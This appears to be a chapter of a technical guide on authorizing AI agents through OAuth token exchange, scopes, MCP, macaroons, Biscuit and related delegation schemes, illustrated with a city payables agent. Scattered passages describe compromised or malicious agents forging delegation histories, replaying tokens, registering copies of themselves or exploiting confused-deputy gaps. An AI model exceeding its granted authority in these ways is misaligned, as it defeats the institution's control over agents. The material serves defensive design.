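The ledger can now identify the payables agent as the caller. To decide whether the agent may prepare the €4,200 payment, the city has to combine that identity with the officer's permissions, the task she set and the rules in force. The authorization server does part of this work when it issues a token, and the ledger does the rest when the agent uses the token.

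### The calculation

For an agent acting for a user, effective authority is an intersection, meaning the actions that several sets have in common:

`effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ grant ∩ policy now`

"User" is everything the user may do. "Agent" is everything the institution lets this agent do for anyone. "Grant" is what the user or an administrator has handed over for this task, and "policy now" is what the institution's rules allow at the moment of the request. An agent working on its own account, such as one that lists overdue invoices every night, has no user behind it, so the first term drops out:

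`effective authority = agent ∩ grant ∩ policy now`

For invoice 1187, suppose the officer may read invoices, prepare payments and approve them. Suppose also that the city blocks payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week.

| Set | Reading invoices | Preparing payments | Approving payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the officer) | All | Up to €10,000 | Up to €10,000 |
| Agent | All | Up to €5,000 | None |
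| Grant | Invoice 1187 | €4,200 to that invoice's supplier | None |
| Policy now | All | Only if the bank details are at least a week old | Only if the bank details are at least a week old |
| Effective authority | Invoice 1187 | €4,200 to that supplier, if the details are old enough | None |

The agent can prepare the payment but can't finish it, so the officer has to approve it herself in the ledger. If the invoice were for €7,000, the agent couldn't prepare the payment because it would exceed the agent's own limit, even though the officer could prepare it by hand. If a clerk with a €1,000 limit asked the agent to pay invoice 1187, the agent couldn't prepare that payment either, because it would exceed the clerk's limit.

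*Bounded Agents* defines the operation more formally. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted data classifications D, and a list X of actions that the agent may not combine. Two scopes combine as follows:

`S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)`

Combining scopes keeps only the permissions they all share, along with every prohibition from any of them. The list X is useful where two actions are harmless separately but risky together, such as reading suppliers' bank details and sending email outside the city. Scopes can be combined in any order, and adding another can never widen the result. The protection depends on how finely the institution divides its action types. If "edit supplier" covers changes to both the phone number and the bank account, no intersection can allow changes to only the phone number.

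An application can do this calculation with two lookups. OpenFGA's *task based authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, describes adding the task as a principal alongside the users. The application checks whether the user has access to the resource, then whether the task has permission for the action, and proceeds only if both checks pass.

### What happens when a term is missing

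Under impersonation, a program acts for someone using credentials that identify only that person. If the payables agent uses the officer's password, or a token that names only her, the ledger applies only her permissions. The agent can then both prepare and approve a €10,000 payment. The city's policy still contains the €5,000 limit, but the ledger doesn't apply it because nothing in the request shows that an agent is calling.

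If an agent instead runs under a broad service account, access checks consider the account's permissions and not the user's. Suppose the personnel department's agent uses an account that can open every employee's file. A clerk in the parks department asks the agent what the finance director earns. The clerk is not allowed to open that file, but the account is, so the agent returns the salary. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because someone without permission has gotten it to use its own.

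The city could instruct the agent in its prompt to refuse these questions, but that leaves the decision to a language model. The personnel system can make the decision itself only if it receives the identity of whoever asked.

### Three ways to obtain a token

In OAuth's vocabulary, the agent is a client and the ledger is a resource server. When a user delegates authority to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorization code flow, which works like this with the usual protections:

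1. The agent sends the officer's browser to the city's authorization server with the agent's identifier, the scopes it wants and a hash of a random value it has just generated.
2. The officer signs in, preferably with a method that a fake login page can't capture, such as a passkey, and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once.
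4. The agent sends the code and the random value directly to the server, and authenticates with its own credential, such as its SPIFFE certificate.
5. The server checks that the code, the value and the agent all belong to the same request, then issues an access token.

Web addresses end up in browser histories and proxy logs, so the server doesn't send the token through the browser. A thief who copies the code still lacks the random value and the agent's private key. The officer's password never reaches the agent. Kasselman and colleagues also rule out static client secrets for the fourth step.

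The client credentials flow involves no user. The agent authenticates to the server, requests scopes and receives a token in its own name. This suits scheduled jobs such as the nightly list of overdue invoices. It is also the easiest flow to build. However, a developer who uses it for requests from users recreates the broad service account, though with tokens that expire sooner.

The user has often already signed in somewhere else. For example, the officer may type her request into a staff portal that holds a token for her, valid only at the portal. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The agent sends the authorization server the officer's token (the subject token) and a token identifying itself (the actor token), along with the service and scopes it needs. The server checks both tokens, applies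 its policy and issues a new token for the ledger.

The standard covers both impersonation and delegation, and which one the city gets can depend on whether its request includes an actor token. The guide *oauth token exchange*, from the identity vendor Descope, explains that a subject token on its own produces impersonation, because the server has no actor to name. With an actor token, the server can issue a token that names both parties. The officer's original token can also include a `may_act` field, which lists the parties allowed to exchange it. A server that checks this field can reject any other program that obtains the token.

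### Inside the token

After the exchange, the agent's token for the ledger might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.city.example",
  "sub": "finance-officer-27",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent" },
  "client_id": "spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent",
  "aud": "https://ledger.city.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.prepare",
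  "iat": 1794819600,
  "exp": 1794819900
}
```

| Field | Meaning | How the ledger uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorization server that signed the token | Picks the public key for checking the signature |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | Looks up the officer's permissions |
| `act` (actor) | The party using that authority | Looks up the agent's permissions and logs its name |
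| `client_id` (client) | The software that obtained the token | Checks that it matches the authenticated caller |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | Rejects tokens meant for other services |
| `scope` | The permissions granted | Rejects any other operation |
| `iat`, `exp` | Issue and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Rejects the token after five minutes |

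The server can also tie the token to the agent's key, as in DPoP.

The actor and client are the same here, but standards writers haven't agreed on which field should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the client field and the user in the subject field. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the agent in the actor field in another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide useful parts, including the actor field, but no consistent way to represent an actor across token types.

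A service can ignore token fields that its developers didn't expect. An older ledger that reads only the subject would give the payables agent all of the officer's permissions that fit within the scope, even though the token correctly identifies the agent. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require resource servers to use both identifiers when deciding on access.

Anyone who obtains a signed token of this kind can usually read it, including the names inside. To protect the officer's details, the authorization server can instead issue a meaningless string. The ledger sends the string back to the server, which returns what it stands for and whether the token is still active. This requires an extra network call.

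### Naming the payee and the amount

The scope `payments.prepare` cannot specify an amount or a payee. With the sample token, the agent could prepare a payment to any supplier, up to its €5,000 limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". In the paper's simulations, authorization by scope allowed every call that kept the operator but changed the recipient or the amount.

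The city could define narrower scopes, but with 400 suppliers and ten bands of payment size, it would need 4,000 of them to cover every combination. Each scope would still allow a wrong amount that fell within its band.

Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard, lets a client describe the permission it wants as structured data in a field named `authorization_details`. The standard's example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", complete with the merchant's bank account. The payables agent could request this:

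```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_preparation",
  "locations": ["https://ledger.city.example"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4200.00" },
  "supplier": "S-302",
  "invoice": "1187"
}]
```

The authorization server can show the officer the supplier and the amount before she approves, and the ledger can reject a payment that differs from either. This takes more work than adding a scope, because the ledger's developers have to agree on these fields with whoever runs the authorization server and then write code to enforce them.

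Liu and colleagues use the same field to carry a policy written in the policy language Rego. In their shopping example, the agent may add an item to the cart if it costs no more than $50. The service evaluates this rule on each request, so one approval can cover several purchases. However, the agent itself proposes the policy. The authorization server checks the policy's syntax and safety and shows the user an interpretation of it, so the limit depends on whether that interpretation is accurate and the user reads it carefully. Liu and colleagues also describe scope as the outer boundary while giving policy precedence over scope. A service should allow a request only if both the scope and the policy permit it, because otherwise a broad policy could override a narrow scope.

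Sharma and colleagues argue that even Rich Authorization Requests are inadequate for agents, because each call needs its own grant and the user has to confirm every step. Some values also aren't known when the user approves the task. For example, if she asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance, the amount is unknown until the bank reports the balance.

An alternative, PAuth, sends the user's request to every service involved. Each service uses a language model once to translate the request into a formula for the call it should receive. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase's formula requires the amount to equal Citi's reported balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance together with a record of where the figure came from, so the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and refers a payment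 of $101 to the user.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. But they built the test set themselves, and they assume that requests are unambiguous, users review each task carefully, and services report their own data truthfully. A fraudulent invoice already in the city's ledger would probably pass, since the payment would match the ledger's record. Every service also needs access to a language model and to the user's request.

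Specifying an exact payee and amount doesn't limit how often the agent can pay. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent with a narrow, fixed scope made a legitimate payment twice. The sample token lasts five minutes, so the payables agent could also pay invoice 1187 twice, signing a new, valid request each time. To prevent this, the ledger has to record that the agent has already used the grant.

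### Choosing permissions from a task description

Someone or something still has to turn an objective like "pay invoice 1187" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the objective a mission and expect a planning step to translate it, but they leave the method out of their draft. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting the user's instructions into a structured permission language that people can review and audit, because natural language alone is too unreliable as a security control.

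*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) makes the authorization server responsible for limiting an agent's permissions. A trusted proxy records the user's request before it reaches the agent. When the agent asks for access to a tool, the server compares the tool's description with the user's recorded request and grants access only if they match. If the agent adds an extra permission to its own request, the server should therefore refuse that permission.

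To test this, they collected tools from 12 public tool servers and had GPT-4o write 1,056 tasks that needed one tool, 1,056 that needed two, and 1,056 that needed three. They then simulated equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate requests. Of the inappropriate requests, 80% were for another tool on the right server and 20% were for a tool on an unrelated server.

They compared two methods. In the similarity method, a language model describes an ideal tool for the task, and the server looks for the closest real one. In the reasoning method, the server simply asks the model whether the requested tool suits the task. The results on the test tasks were as follows:

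| Method | Tools needed | Approvals that were correct | Needed tools that were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 99% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 93% | 99% |
| Reasoning | 2 | 89% | 82% |
| Reasoning | 3 | 81% | 57% |

The similarity method almost never approved a wrong tool but refused nearly half of the right ones. Asking the model directly worked well when a task needed one tool. When a task needed three, about a fifth of the tools the model approved were unnecessary, and it refused 43% of the necessary ones. A task can fail if it lacks a single tool, and 78% of the three-tool tasks were missing at least one permission.

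Task wording seems to explain part of this. On an existing dataset whose tasks tend to spell out each action, the reasoning method approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues had told GPT-4o to write tasks that didn't ask for the tools directly, which is probably closer to how an officer talks.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) used the same dataset but replaced the language model with a small, fast text encoder. The encoder ranks 1,217 permissions by how closely their descriptions match the request and grants up to a fixed number of them. With a maximum of ten, 90.9% of requests received every permission they needed, compared with 37.4% when a large language model was asked to pick the exact permissions.

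The encoder was reliable largely because it granted more permissions than requests needed. When it could grant up to ten permissions per request, 75.6% of those it granted were unnecessary. Lowering the maximum to three cut the unnecessary share to 40.2%, but only 67.7% of requests then got every permission they needed. With a maximum of 60, 96.9% of requests got every permission they needed, but 95.4% of the permissions granted were unnecessary.

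Veski and colleagues also report that their system reduces unnecessary privileges by 99.5% compared with giving an agent all of the user's permissions. Both figures are accurate, but the 75.6% is more useful to an administrator who wants to know what a typical token contains. The extra permissions could be harmless, or one could let the agent delete a supplier. Veski and colleagues rely on agents to remove the extra permissions later, when they pass work on.

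A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu treats a grant as minimal if it covers the task and no other grant could do so while allowing only some of the same operations. Several minimal grants existed, none containing another, for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's table and 29.8% to 33.3% of those built from the table for Microsoft Graph, which covers Microsoft's mail, files and directory.

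For example, either of two permissions is enough to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The other allows 565, but only 61 of them change anything. An institution might prefer the first to limit leaks, or the second to limit damage. Microsoft gives its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the level often doesn't distinguish between them. Two permissions for managing access grants are both level 4, although one covers 355 endpoints and the other 11.

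Xu then offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four risk measures. In a separate test with only minimal grants, the models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% when Xu also told them how many operations each permission covered. Apparently, a permission's name is a poor guide to how much it covers. Xu derived the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face this choice. Xu advises showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which would at least let someone accountable see the choice.

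Developers can also train an agent to grant less access when it delegates work. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent divides a land-boundary review among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained version gave each analyst a narrower set of tools and files than the untrained version did, and the review still succeeded. One case is weak evidence, and an authorization server would still have to enforce the limits in case the model set them badly.

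### Access across organisations

Suppose the agent needs to confirm that the goods on invoice 1187 arrived, and the delivery records are on an outside procurement service. That service has its own authorization server, which won't accept a token meant for the city's ledger.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity chaining. The agent exchanges its current token at the city's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the procurement service's server. It presents the grant there and receives an access token for the delivery records. The procurement service must already trust the city's signing key, but it doesn't need the officer's password or a separate account for every city employee's agent.

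The Identity Assertion grant is a version of this for institutions whose applications all trust one identity provider. When the officer signs in, the identity provider issues a statement. The agent exchanges this statement for an assertion about her and presents the assertion to the other server, so she doesn't have to sign in again. The drafts still differ on details. Liu and colleagues have the agent present the sign-in statement without exchanging it first.

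The agent gets only the authority that both organisations' policies allow. The city can refuse to issue the assertion if its policy doesn't allow this agent to use the procurement service. The procurement service can refuse or narrow the token under its own rules.

The procurement service also has to determine which of its accounts belongs to the officer. Liu and colleagues require the final token to use her identifier at the outside service, not the one her agent uses, and suggest that the server find it through linked accounts or an email address. A wrong match gives the agent someone else's permissions, even though every signature is valid. Matching by email is risky if the city reassigns addresses when employees leave.

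### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language-model applications to outside services. A developer puts an MCP server in front of a service, and the server gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions. The city might run an MCP server for its ledger, with tools for reading invoices, preparing payments and editing supplier records.

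MCP originally had no authentication. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes how MCP's developers settled on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth that requires the random value in the authorization code flow. It recommends that MCP servers leave sign-in and permission decisions to a separate authorization server. A city can then manage its agents with the same accounts and policies it uses for staff.

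MCP's authorization covers only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. It doesn't determine which scope each tool requires, so a server's developer can accept a valid token and let the agent call every tool on the server. If the city wants its payables agent to read invoices but never edit suppliers, the developer has to define separate scopes for those tools and check them on every call.

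The protocol recommends that agents start with few scopes and request more as they need them. Xu simulated this with 23,448 workflows on Google's services. An agent that took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step almost always ended up with no more permission than the whole workflow required. But Google's scopes are unusually fine-grained, and an MCP server with a single scope for all its tools would gain nothing from this approach.

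The MCP server also needs access to the ledger, and South notes that developers often use custom arrangements for this. If the server uses one powerful ledger account for everyone, the officer's identity no longer affects what the ledger permits, even though the agent presented a correct token. The server should instead exchange the agent's token for a new one that is valid at the ledger and still names the officer. Forwarding the original token would spread a credential meant for one service to another, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against it.

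An institution can't sensibly decide what an agent may do if it doesn't know whose agent it is. To let any agent connect to any server, MCP relied on dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself and immediately receives an identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. One proposed remedy is to use a web address as the client's identifier and publish the client's details there, which at least ties the agent to whoever controls the site.

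### Commercial systems

Okta, an identity provider, sells a form of the Identity Assertion grant as Cross App Access. The employer's administrators decide centrally which applications may connect to one another on a user's behalf, instead of each employee clicking through consent screens. El Helou and colleagues credit Cross App Access with giving the identity provider more visibility and control after the initial sign-in, but point out that it doesn't compare what the agent requests with what the user asked for. An agent told to check one delivery could still request every permission the administrators allow.

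Microsoft Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as employees and applications. An administrator creates a blueprint for a type of agent and derives individual identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials, which saves managing a secret for each agent but makes the blueprint's credential especially valuable to a thief. The directory also records a human sponsor for an agent, which SPIRE's register has no field for. Delegated permissions let an agent act for a user, but only where that user also has access. Application permissions let an agent act alone, and an application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it.

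Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity mainly stores credentials for outside services. It gives each agent a workload identity and keeps the tokens it obtains in an encrypted vault, indexed by both agent and user, so that an agent working for one employee doesn't get another employee's token. It supports OAuth's authorization code and client credentials flows. It can also store API keys for services that don't use OAuth, but the vault can't narrow the permissions the service gave a key.

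## How one agent passes authority to another

The payables agent now has a token for the ledger. Before it prepares the €4,200 payment, it asks a second agent to compare invoice 1187 with the city's purchase order. The second agent has its own SPIFFE identity and needs to read one invoice for this job, so the payables agent has to give it permission to read only that invoice.

### The subset rule

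Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an IETF draft that lists requirements without proposing a mechanism, defines attenuation as narrowing authority at each delegation step, so that the giver never confers more than it holds. If A₀ is the authority in the original grant, and A₁, A₂ and so on are what successive agents receive, then:

`A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ`

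The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. It allows the two sets to be equal, so an agent could pass on everything it has and still satisfy the formula. Least privilege requires a tighter bound, which follows from the calculation of effective authority:

`A(recipient) ⊆ A(giver) ∩ limit(recipient) ∩ grant(subtask)`

For the checking agent, the sets are:

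| Set | Reading invoices | Preparing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Giver (the payables agent's token) | All | Up to €5,000 |
| City's limit for the checking agent | All | None |
| Grant for this check | Invoice 1187 | None |
| Correct result | Invoice 1187 | None |
| Result of forwarding the original token | All | Up to €5,000 |

Forwarding breaks the rule because the ledger reads the payables agent's name in the token and applies that agent's limit. The checking agent can then prepare payments, although the city never gave it that right. If the authorization server tied the token to the payables agent's key, the forwarded copy won't work on its own. But a developer may get around this by sharing the private key too.

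### Asking the authorization server at each step

The city can use token exchange again for the second agent. The payables agent obtains a token that only the checking agent accepts and sends it along with the request. The checking agent presents that token to the authorization server, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for permission to read invoices at the ledger. The server applies its policy and issues a token containing these fields:

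```json
{
  "sub": "finance-officer-27",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://city.example/finance/checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://ledger.city.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the call, and the inner one is the agent that delegated to it. A longer chain adds more layers, with the earliest agent innermost. The scope covers every invoice, so the server also has to include structured authorization details to limit the token to invoice 1187.

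Jones and colleagues require the ledger to base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". They reason that the current actor already represents the whole delegation history. The authorization server handled each step and could have refused it, so the ledger doesn't have to evaluate agents it has never dealt with.

This keeps the ledger simple but limits what it can enforce. If the city forbids payments in which an outside company's agent took part, the authorization server has to apply that rule before it issues the token, because the ledger isn't allowed to reject a request based on an inner actor. The history is also only as reliable as the server's checks. The agents don't sign their own steps, and the standard doesn't require the server to confirm that the two tokens in an exchange come from the same task. A compromised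 agent could therefore combine its own identity with a token left over from another task, and the server might sign a false history.

The standard also does not guarantee attenuation. Jones and colleagues say a new token may be narrower than the old one, but they leave the decision to the server's policy. A client can also widen its access by accident when it requests several services at once, because each scope then applies at every service. For example, a token meant for reading the ledger and writing to the document archive would also allow writing to the ledger if both services recognise the same scope names.

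Withdrawing authority also takes extra work, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the officer cancels the task and the server revokes the payables agent's token, the checking agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the city has built a way to pass the revocation on.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and checking the chain of actors. Some disclose every actor to the service, while others disclose a subset or only the current actor. An institution may have good reason to hide part of the chain. For example, the full chain could show a supplier how a city organises its finance department.

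### Transaction tokens

A single request to the ledger may pass through a gateway, a service that checks bank details and a payment service. Calling the authorization server before each of these steps would be slow. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, a draft that the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted, propose one short-lived token for the whole chain. A service at the edge of the trust domain exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token, which might contain:

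```json
{
  "aud": "city.example",
  "txn": "b7f2-4c19",
  "sub": "finance-officer-27",
  "req_wl": "spiffe://city.example/ledger/gateway",
  "scope": "payment.prepare",
  "tctx": { "invoice": "1187", "amount": "4200.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "iat": 1794819600,
  "exp": 1794819720
}
```

Here `txn` is a unique number for the transaction, `req_wl` is the workload that requested the token, and `tctx` holds details that must not change. Each service checks the signature and passes the token on unmodified. If a compromised service in the middle changes the amount to €4,900, the payment service can detect this by comparing the request with the token.

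A transaction token limits the whole chain to one transaction, but it doesn't give each service less authority than the one before. If the checking agent received this token, it could present the token to the payment service. The payment service would have to refuse based on the caller's identity, which it can still check because a transaction token doesn't replace authentication. The token service can also issue a narrower replacement, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that frequent replacement could defeat the purpose of having one token.

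The token service must not grant a wider scope than the original access token had, and it must reject a request if it can't determine that scope. But some transactions begin inside the domain, without an access token. A workload may then name the user in an object it hasn't signed. The draft lets each institution decide which workloads may do this. If the city let the payables agent do so without restriction, the agent could start a transaction in any employee's name.

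A thief can replay a stolen transaction token until it expires, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues want tokens to last minutes or less. A service can also refuse transaction numbers it has already seen, as with signed requests. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a separate proposal, adapts the format to agents that act on their own or on someone else's behalf.

### Macaroons

An agent that holds a macaroon can narrow the token's authority without contacting the issuer. Google researchers introduced the format in 2014 as an improved web cookie. Hacking Distributed (2014) gives the example of a start-up that claims to need only a user's address book. The user would have to trust that claim if she handed over an ordinary token, but she can limit a macaroon to the address book before sharing it.

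The limits are called caveats, and a function named HMAC protects them. HMAC takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key. A macaroon chains these computations, using each output as the key for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 5521")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "service = ledger")
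s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "invoice = 1187")
```

K is the issuer's secret key. Suppose the payables agent's macaroon contains the first two messages and the string s1. To delegate, the agent adds the last two messages and computes s2, then s3. It gives the checking agent all four messages and s3, but not s1 or s2.

To remove the limit to invoice 1187, the checking agent would have to present the first three messages with s2. It can't recover s2, because s2 was the key that produced s3, and it can't compute s2 from the beginning without K. It can still add a fifth message and pass on a narrower macaroon, such as one that expires in one minute. The protection fails if the checking agent finds s1 or s2 elsewhere, such as in a log.

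To check the macaroon, the ledger recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then allows the request only if every caveat holds, so adding a caveat can never add a permission. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the cloud company Fly.io, the verification code is about eight lines long.

A service that holds K can verify macaroons, but it can also create unrestricted ones, so an institution that gives K to ten services has to trust all ten. In CAPMAS, Veski and colleagues instead keep K on one server, and services send macaroons there to be checked. An agent can delegate without contacting the server by copying its macaroon and adding the sub-task, the target and any restrictions. But when another agent uses the copy, the receiving service has to wait while the server recomputes the chain and checks what the caveats mean. Each user request has its own secret,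 so deleting that secret would disable every macaroon derived from it.

Macaroons are also bearer tokens by default. Madden (2024) shows how standard OAuth fields can serve as caveats, including the one that ties a token to a key. The payables agent could therefore add a caveat that only the checking agent's key can satisfy. Madden also notes that macaroons have no formal standard, which is a good reason to hesitate. The Fly.io article calls them "more talked about than implemented".

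### Biscuit

Biscuit tokens replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer writes a first block containing the original permissions and the public half of a new, temporary key pair. It signs the block with its long-term private key and gives the holder the temporary private key. To add a limit, the holder writes another block, which includes the public half of a second temporary pair, and signs it with the first temporary private key. The holder then passes on both blocks and the second private key, but not the first.

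The checking agent can't remove the last block, because it would need the first temporary private key to use or extend the shorter token. The ledger needs only the issuer's public key to verify the whole chain, and can't create tokens with that key. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a paper on establishing trust offline, notes that services can verify Biscuit tokens without an online check.

Biscuit also has a small logic language for writing limits. The payables agent's block could contain this line:

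`check if operation("read"), resource("invoice/1187")`

The ledger supplies facts about the request, such as the operation and the invoice number, and the check passes only if those facts match its conditions. By default, facts in later blocks can't satisfy the rules that grant permission, so the checking agent can't gain permission by adding a line that declares it an administrator.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses Biscuit for chains of agents and a plain signed token for a single step. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so five add just under two kilobytes. Verification takes less than a millisecond even after five delegations, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. The system rejected all 600 attack attempts. In two categories, excessively long chains and attempts to evade the audit record, only the chained design caught the attack. Prakash designed both the system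 and the attacks, so the result mostly shows that the code enforces the rules he wrote.

### AgentEnvelope

McPhillips (2026), in *AgentEnvelope*, an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, does away with the issued token. An institution keeps one root secret and derives further secrets from it:

`root → domain seed → action envelope → action seed → agent address`

The domain seed covers a class of work, such as the city's finance tasks. The action envelope precisely describes one permitted action, including the operation, the resource, the time window and any limits. Combining the seed and the envelope produces a private key for that action alone, and the agent address is that key's public counterpart. To its holder, a key for reading invoice 1187 therefore appears unrelated to a key for reading invoice 1188. The checking agent can't work out the city's root or any neighbouring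 key from its own key.

The payables agent shouldn't hold the domain seed, because it could then derive keys for every finance task. McPhillips instead lets it hold a signed permit to request keys within set limits. The seed holder checks the request and derives the key. Attenuation depends on that check, whereas the holder of a macaroon or Biscuit can narrow the token alone.

To verify a request offline, the ledger uses a public record that pairs the agent address with the envelope. The ledger checks the envelope's hash, the time window and the signature. It can't repeat the derivation because it doesn't have the root. The city therefore still needs a reliable way to tell the ledger which public records are genuine. McPhillips acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has already used it.

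To handle the withdrawal of authority, the draft adds a separate state called legitimacy. In its example, a robot holds a signed order to collect a trolley from bay 7, but someone has moved the trolley to bay 4. The signature is still valid, but an independent evaluator marks the order as no longer legitimate. McPhillips advises against letting the robot make that decision for itself. A service that uses this protection has to fetch the current state, so it loses some of the benefit of offline checking.

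### Withdrawal and the meaning of a limit

| Mechanism | Who can verify | What passing on narrower authority requires | How to withdraw it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Any service with the server's public key | A call to the server | Revoke each issued token; services must check for revocation |
| Transaction token | Any service in the trust domain | A replacement from the token service | Usually wait a few minutes for expiry |
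| Macaroon | Whoever has the secret key, or a service that asks them | Nothing from the issuer | Delete the secret or block the grant |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Nothing from the issuer | Send services a list of revoked blocks |
| AgentEnvelope | Anyone with a genuine public record | A new key from the holder of the seed | Change the record or its legitimacy state |

None of these mechanisms ensures that two services will interpret a limit the same way. The procurement service may have its own invoice 1187, from a different supplier. "Read" may include downloading attachments at one service but not at another. Biscuit's logic gives the same answer everywhere for the same facts, but services can describe their facts differently. AgentEnvelope standardizes the envelope's format but not the meaning of operation names. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that, without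 a shared vocabulary, a service often can't tell mechanically whether a later OAuth scope is narrower than an earlier one.

Services also differ in what they do with a limit they don't recognise. A macaroon is safe only if the service rejects it when it contains a caveat the service doesn't understand. Tulshibagwale and colleagues instead require services to ignore unfamiliar fields in transaction tokens. That makes it easy to add new information, but if the city adds a `max_amount` field, an older service will accept the token and ignore the maximum.

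### Limiting contact between agents

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether one agent may contact another at all, a question that comes before permissions. Users register each agent with a central Provider and write a contact policy that lists which agents may contact it and how many one-time keys each may receive.

When the payables agent wants to contact the checking agent, it asks the Provider, which checks the policy and returns one of the checking agent's one-time public keys. The two agents combine this key with the payables agent's long-term key to derive a shared secret. The checking agent then creates an access token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the payables agent's public key, and encrypts it with the secret. Later requests go directly between the agents until the token expires or reaches its request limit.

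Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. The system blocked seven, including ones that used a stolen token, a false identity or an agent that tried to register copies of itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and the system could only limit the token's lifetime and number of requests. The total exposure may exceed one token's limit. If a policy allows 15 one-time keys and each token allows ten requests, an agent can send 150 requests before its allowance runs out, unless the user notices and blocks it.

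In a test with two agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider on the US west coast, and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks such as scheduling a meeting, filing an expense report and writing a blog post. This was less than 0.6% of the running time of even the fastest task, since the language models took between 27 and 364 seconds. Allowing more requests per token reduces the number of calls to the Provider but lets a compromised agent make more requests.

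SAGA's token controls whether one agent may contact another, but it has no field for what the receiving agent may do at the ledger. The city would still need one of the other mechanisms to pass on the right to read invoice 1187. SAGA's results assume that the Provider follows the protocol, that nobody tampers with its registers and that an outside service can reliably verify that a new user is human.

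### Identity or capability

These designs reflect an old dispute in computer security between identity-based and capability-based access. In identity-based access, a service identifies the caller and looks up what it may do. In capability-based access, the caller presents an unforgeable object that names a resource and permits an action on it, so the service doesn't need to know who the caller is. *Vouchsafe* cites Miller's *Robust Composition* for the capability model, in which holding a reference gives the holder authority to use it. Macaroons, Biscuit and AgentEnvelope are largely capability-based, while token exchange with a policy lookup is identity-based.

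The strongest argument for capabilities is that they suit the way agents divide work. An agent may create a helper for ten seconds, and no administrator will write a policy for it that quickly. With a capability, the agent can give the helper exactly one permission. An agent that uses capabilities also has to choose which permission to use for each request, which makes it harder to trick into using an unrelated one (the confused-deputy problem). Forbidding delegation doesn't help much. If the payables agent can't give the checking agent access, the payables agent can still read the invoice itself and paste the text into a message, and the ledger's log will show only the payables agent.

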